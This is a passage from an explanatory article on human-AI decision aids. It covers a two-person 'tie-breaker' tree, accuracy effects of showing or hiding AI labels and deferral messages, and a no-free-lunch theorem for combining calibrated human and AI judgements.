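| Colorectal lesions (video) | 77% | 36% | 1.10 | −0.19 |
| Tie-breaker in the tree | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

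The clinicians who read knee scans rejected nearly all advice that contradicted them. The hotel-review workers who saw only the label had both problems. Telling them the model's accuracy mainly changed how much advice they took.

The last row counts the tie-breaker's agreement with the AI as acceptance of advice. On this measure, the tree was hardly better than the average person at telling correct labels from wrong ones (a *d′* of 0.48 against 0.43), but it agreed with the AI far more often. A person with a *d′* of 0.43 who accepted labels as readily as the tree would accept about 70% of the correct ones and 54% of the wrong ones, and would be within half a percentage point of the tree's accuracy.

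Berger and colleagues blame both poor discrimination and too little use of advice. The averages suggest that too little use of advice was the main problem, but this varies by task. On the hotel reviews, people could have matched the tree by accepting more labels. On the book reviews, their bias was already close to neutral, so they could have matched it only with much better discrimination.

The same measures can describe the task itself. In Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Here *d′* measures how well someone can tell a real theme from a false one, and a lower *c* means that they need less evidence to answer "present". People who saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time had a *c* 0.19 lower than people without AI, but their *d′* and accuracy were not significantly different.

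Another group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Their threshold stayed close to that of unaided people, but they were no more accurate, and they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people shown only a recommendation. Hiding the label may therefore preserve people's own thresholds without making them more accurate, and the tree's accuracy depends on counting the AI's judgement as well.

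### How strong is the case for the tree?

In the ten data sets, people saw a label, sometimes with a probability or confidence figure. Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 displays that added explanations or stated the AI's accuracy. They count 11 wins for the tree, two draws and three losses. Three of the wins were over displays that left out the AI's label. In seven of the other eight wins, the interval includes zero.

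All three losses were on the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time. The tree was 6.0 points less accurate than the label with stated accuracy, about 4 points less than the label with shaded highlights and 1.2 points less than the label with similar reviews, though the last difference is within the margin of error. If both people in the tree had flipped coins, it would still have been right on 68.5% of the reviews, which is about its actual accuracy. It outperformed the bare label on this task because even people flipping coins would side with the AI half the time, more often than the workers did.

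The tree also uses more labour, since it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while each display used one person throughout. A fairer test would also give the display a second person for disputed cases. The tree adds expense for a clinic where one doctor reads each scan. But European guidelines already recommend two radiologists for each screening mammogram, so a programme that follows them could save work by using the tree.

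The tree's accuracy depends on who breaks the tie. In the studies that recorded the same people with and without AI, Berger and colleagues divided participants into three groups by unaided accuracy. The tree was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than showing the first person the label when the tie-breaker came from the top group, but 1 to 3.3 points less accurate when the tie-breaker came from the bottom group. The researchers suggest saving the most skilled staff for disputed cases. The benefit is probably smaller than these figures, because they used the same answers to rank people and to calculate the tree's accuracy. Luck can therefore distort the result, as it did with the radiologists' measured skill.

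The tree is also worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 12 points less accurate than people who saw the label and 17 points less accurate than people who worked without AI. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody looks at the case again. For an overseer whose main job is to catch a model's errors, these missed errors could outweigh a higher average accuracy.

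Changing the AI's threshold can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. If the AI flags almost every scan, the tree clears a patient only when both people do. This misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms and more work.

Finally, nobody in these studies made decisions as part of a tree. Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by combining answers that people had already given alone. In practice, a tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, and the first person would know that someone might check their answer. Knowing this could change how carefully either of them works.

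### Telling people that the AI has deferred

The same problem arises when an AI decides the easy cases and passes the rest to people, because researchers often estimate the accuracy of such systems from answers people gave without knowing about the AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people answer differently when they know that the AI has deferred (left the decision to them).

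The researchers asked 198 people to look for animals in 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. An AI had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its prediction was right for exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with each combination of messages. The figures in the second row are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| | No deferral message | "AI model deferred" |
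|---|---|---|
| No label | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Label shown | About 57% | About 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred, without showing its prediction, raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think people took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult and so concentrated harder, but they did not record how long people spent.

Showing the label without the deferral message raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the label was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. By the earlier break-even formula, showing the label lowers overall accuracy when more than 37% of labels are wrong. About 42% were wrong among all the photographs the AI deferred on in the full test set, so hiding the label would probably have been slightly better there too. The effect on the whole system is tiny, however, because the AI deferred on only about 1% of photographs. Bondi and colleagues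 do not expect the specific result to hold across other data sets and uses.

A later experiment was less encouraging. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 doctors and other clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each. For one group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, while the other predictions stayed visible. The table covers only the predictions the system withheld or would have withheld.

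| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The message prevented the extra unneeded treatments that the wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, although they had ticked a box confirming that deferral didn't mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

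The comparison with no AI is imperfect. Every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may have affected the results. The system also had access to the correct answers when it chose what to withhold, which no real system would. Even so, both experiments suggest that people told about a deferral don't answer exactly as they would alone. The same may be true of a tie-breaker who knows that a case is disputed.

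### What no fixed rule can guarantee

Is there a rule for combining two sets of judgements that is always safe to use? Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that there is essentially none under these assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and the aim is to get as many right as possible.
- Each participant, human or AI, gives a calibrated probability, so that when they say 70%, the answer is "yes" 70% of the time.
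- A fixed rule turns these probabilities into a decision. It uses nothing else and involves no chance.

Here, a rule for turning the separate judgements into one decision counts as reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate participant on any task. A theorem shows that every reliable rule always follows the same participant, except possibly when another one is completely certain. So any rule that really combines the judgements will do worse than every participant on some tasks.

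A small example, built in the same way as their proof, shows how this happens. Suppose a person and an AI judge 17 cases.

| Cases | Correct answer | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. For instance, the person gives five cases a 40% chance of being "yes", and two of them are. The person is right on 15 cases and the AI on 14. Averaging their probabilities leads to "yes" every time, which is right on 14 cases.

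If we add 17 more cases with the roles reversed, the person and the AI are each right on 29 of the 34 cases, but the averaging rule is right on only 28. Following whichever is more confident gives the same result.

The tree can fail in this way too, because it is a form of majority vote. Suppose that, out of ten cases, the AI and the first person are both wrong on one, the AI and the second person on another, and the two people on a third. The AI and each person are then right on eight cases, but the tree is right on only seven.

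The theorem shows only that calibration alone can't guarantee complementarity, not that complementarity is impossible or even rare. Peng and colleagues note that the theorem does not obviously extend to questions with more than two answers, and that averaging is reliable when performance is measured by squared error instead of the share of correct answers. They also describe one safe way to combine judgements, in which one participant decides and another overrules only when completely certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because that figure may be wrong for the cases where the two disagree.

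The theorem covers more rules than Campagner and colleagues describe. They limit it to rules that use only the overall accuracy of the person and the AI, but it also covers rules that use both probabilities on every case. As they say, it doesn't apply when the decision can also depend on the case itself. A radiologist who looks at the X-ray again after seeing the AI's answer is not following a fixed rule, so the theorem neither guarantees nor rules out an improvement.

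Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that can make combining judgements work. One is that human and AI errors are independent, which is also an assumption of the tree's formulas. Collecting judgements separately prevents the AI from influencing people, but the two sets of errors can still overlap, as they did in Byun and Wilder's data.

The other is data on how combinations of the two judgements relate to the correct answer. In the 17-case example, anyone who kept records would soon notice that the answer is always "no" when the person gives 40% and the AI gives 80%. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use records of this kind. Their method groups cases so that no model in a whole class can predict much within a group. It then checks past cases to see whether people's judgements predict the correct answer within each group, and uses those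 judgements only in the groups where they do.

They tested the method on detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The radiologists were no more accurate than the models on average, but their judgements could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, whom the method could identify in advance. The method needs past cases with both a separate human judgement and a known answer. The tree needs no such records, but it can't identify which kinds of case people judge better than the AI.
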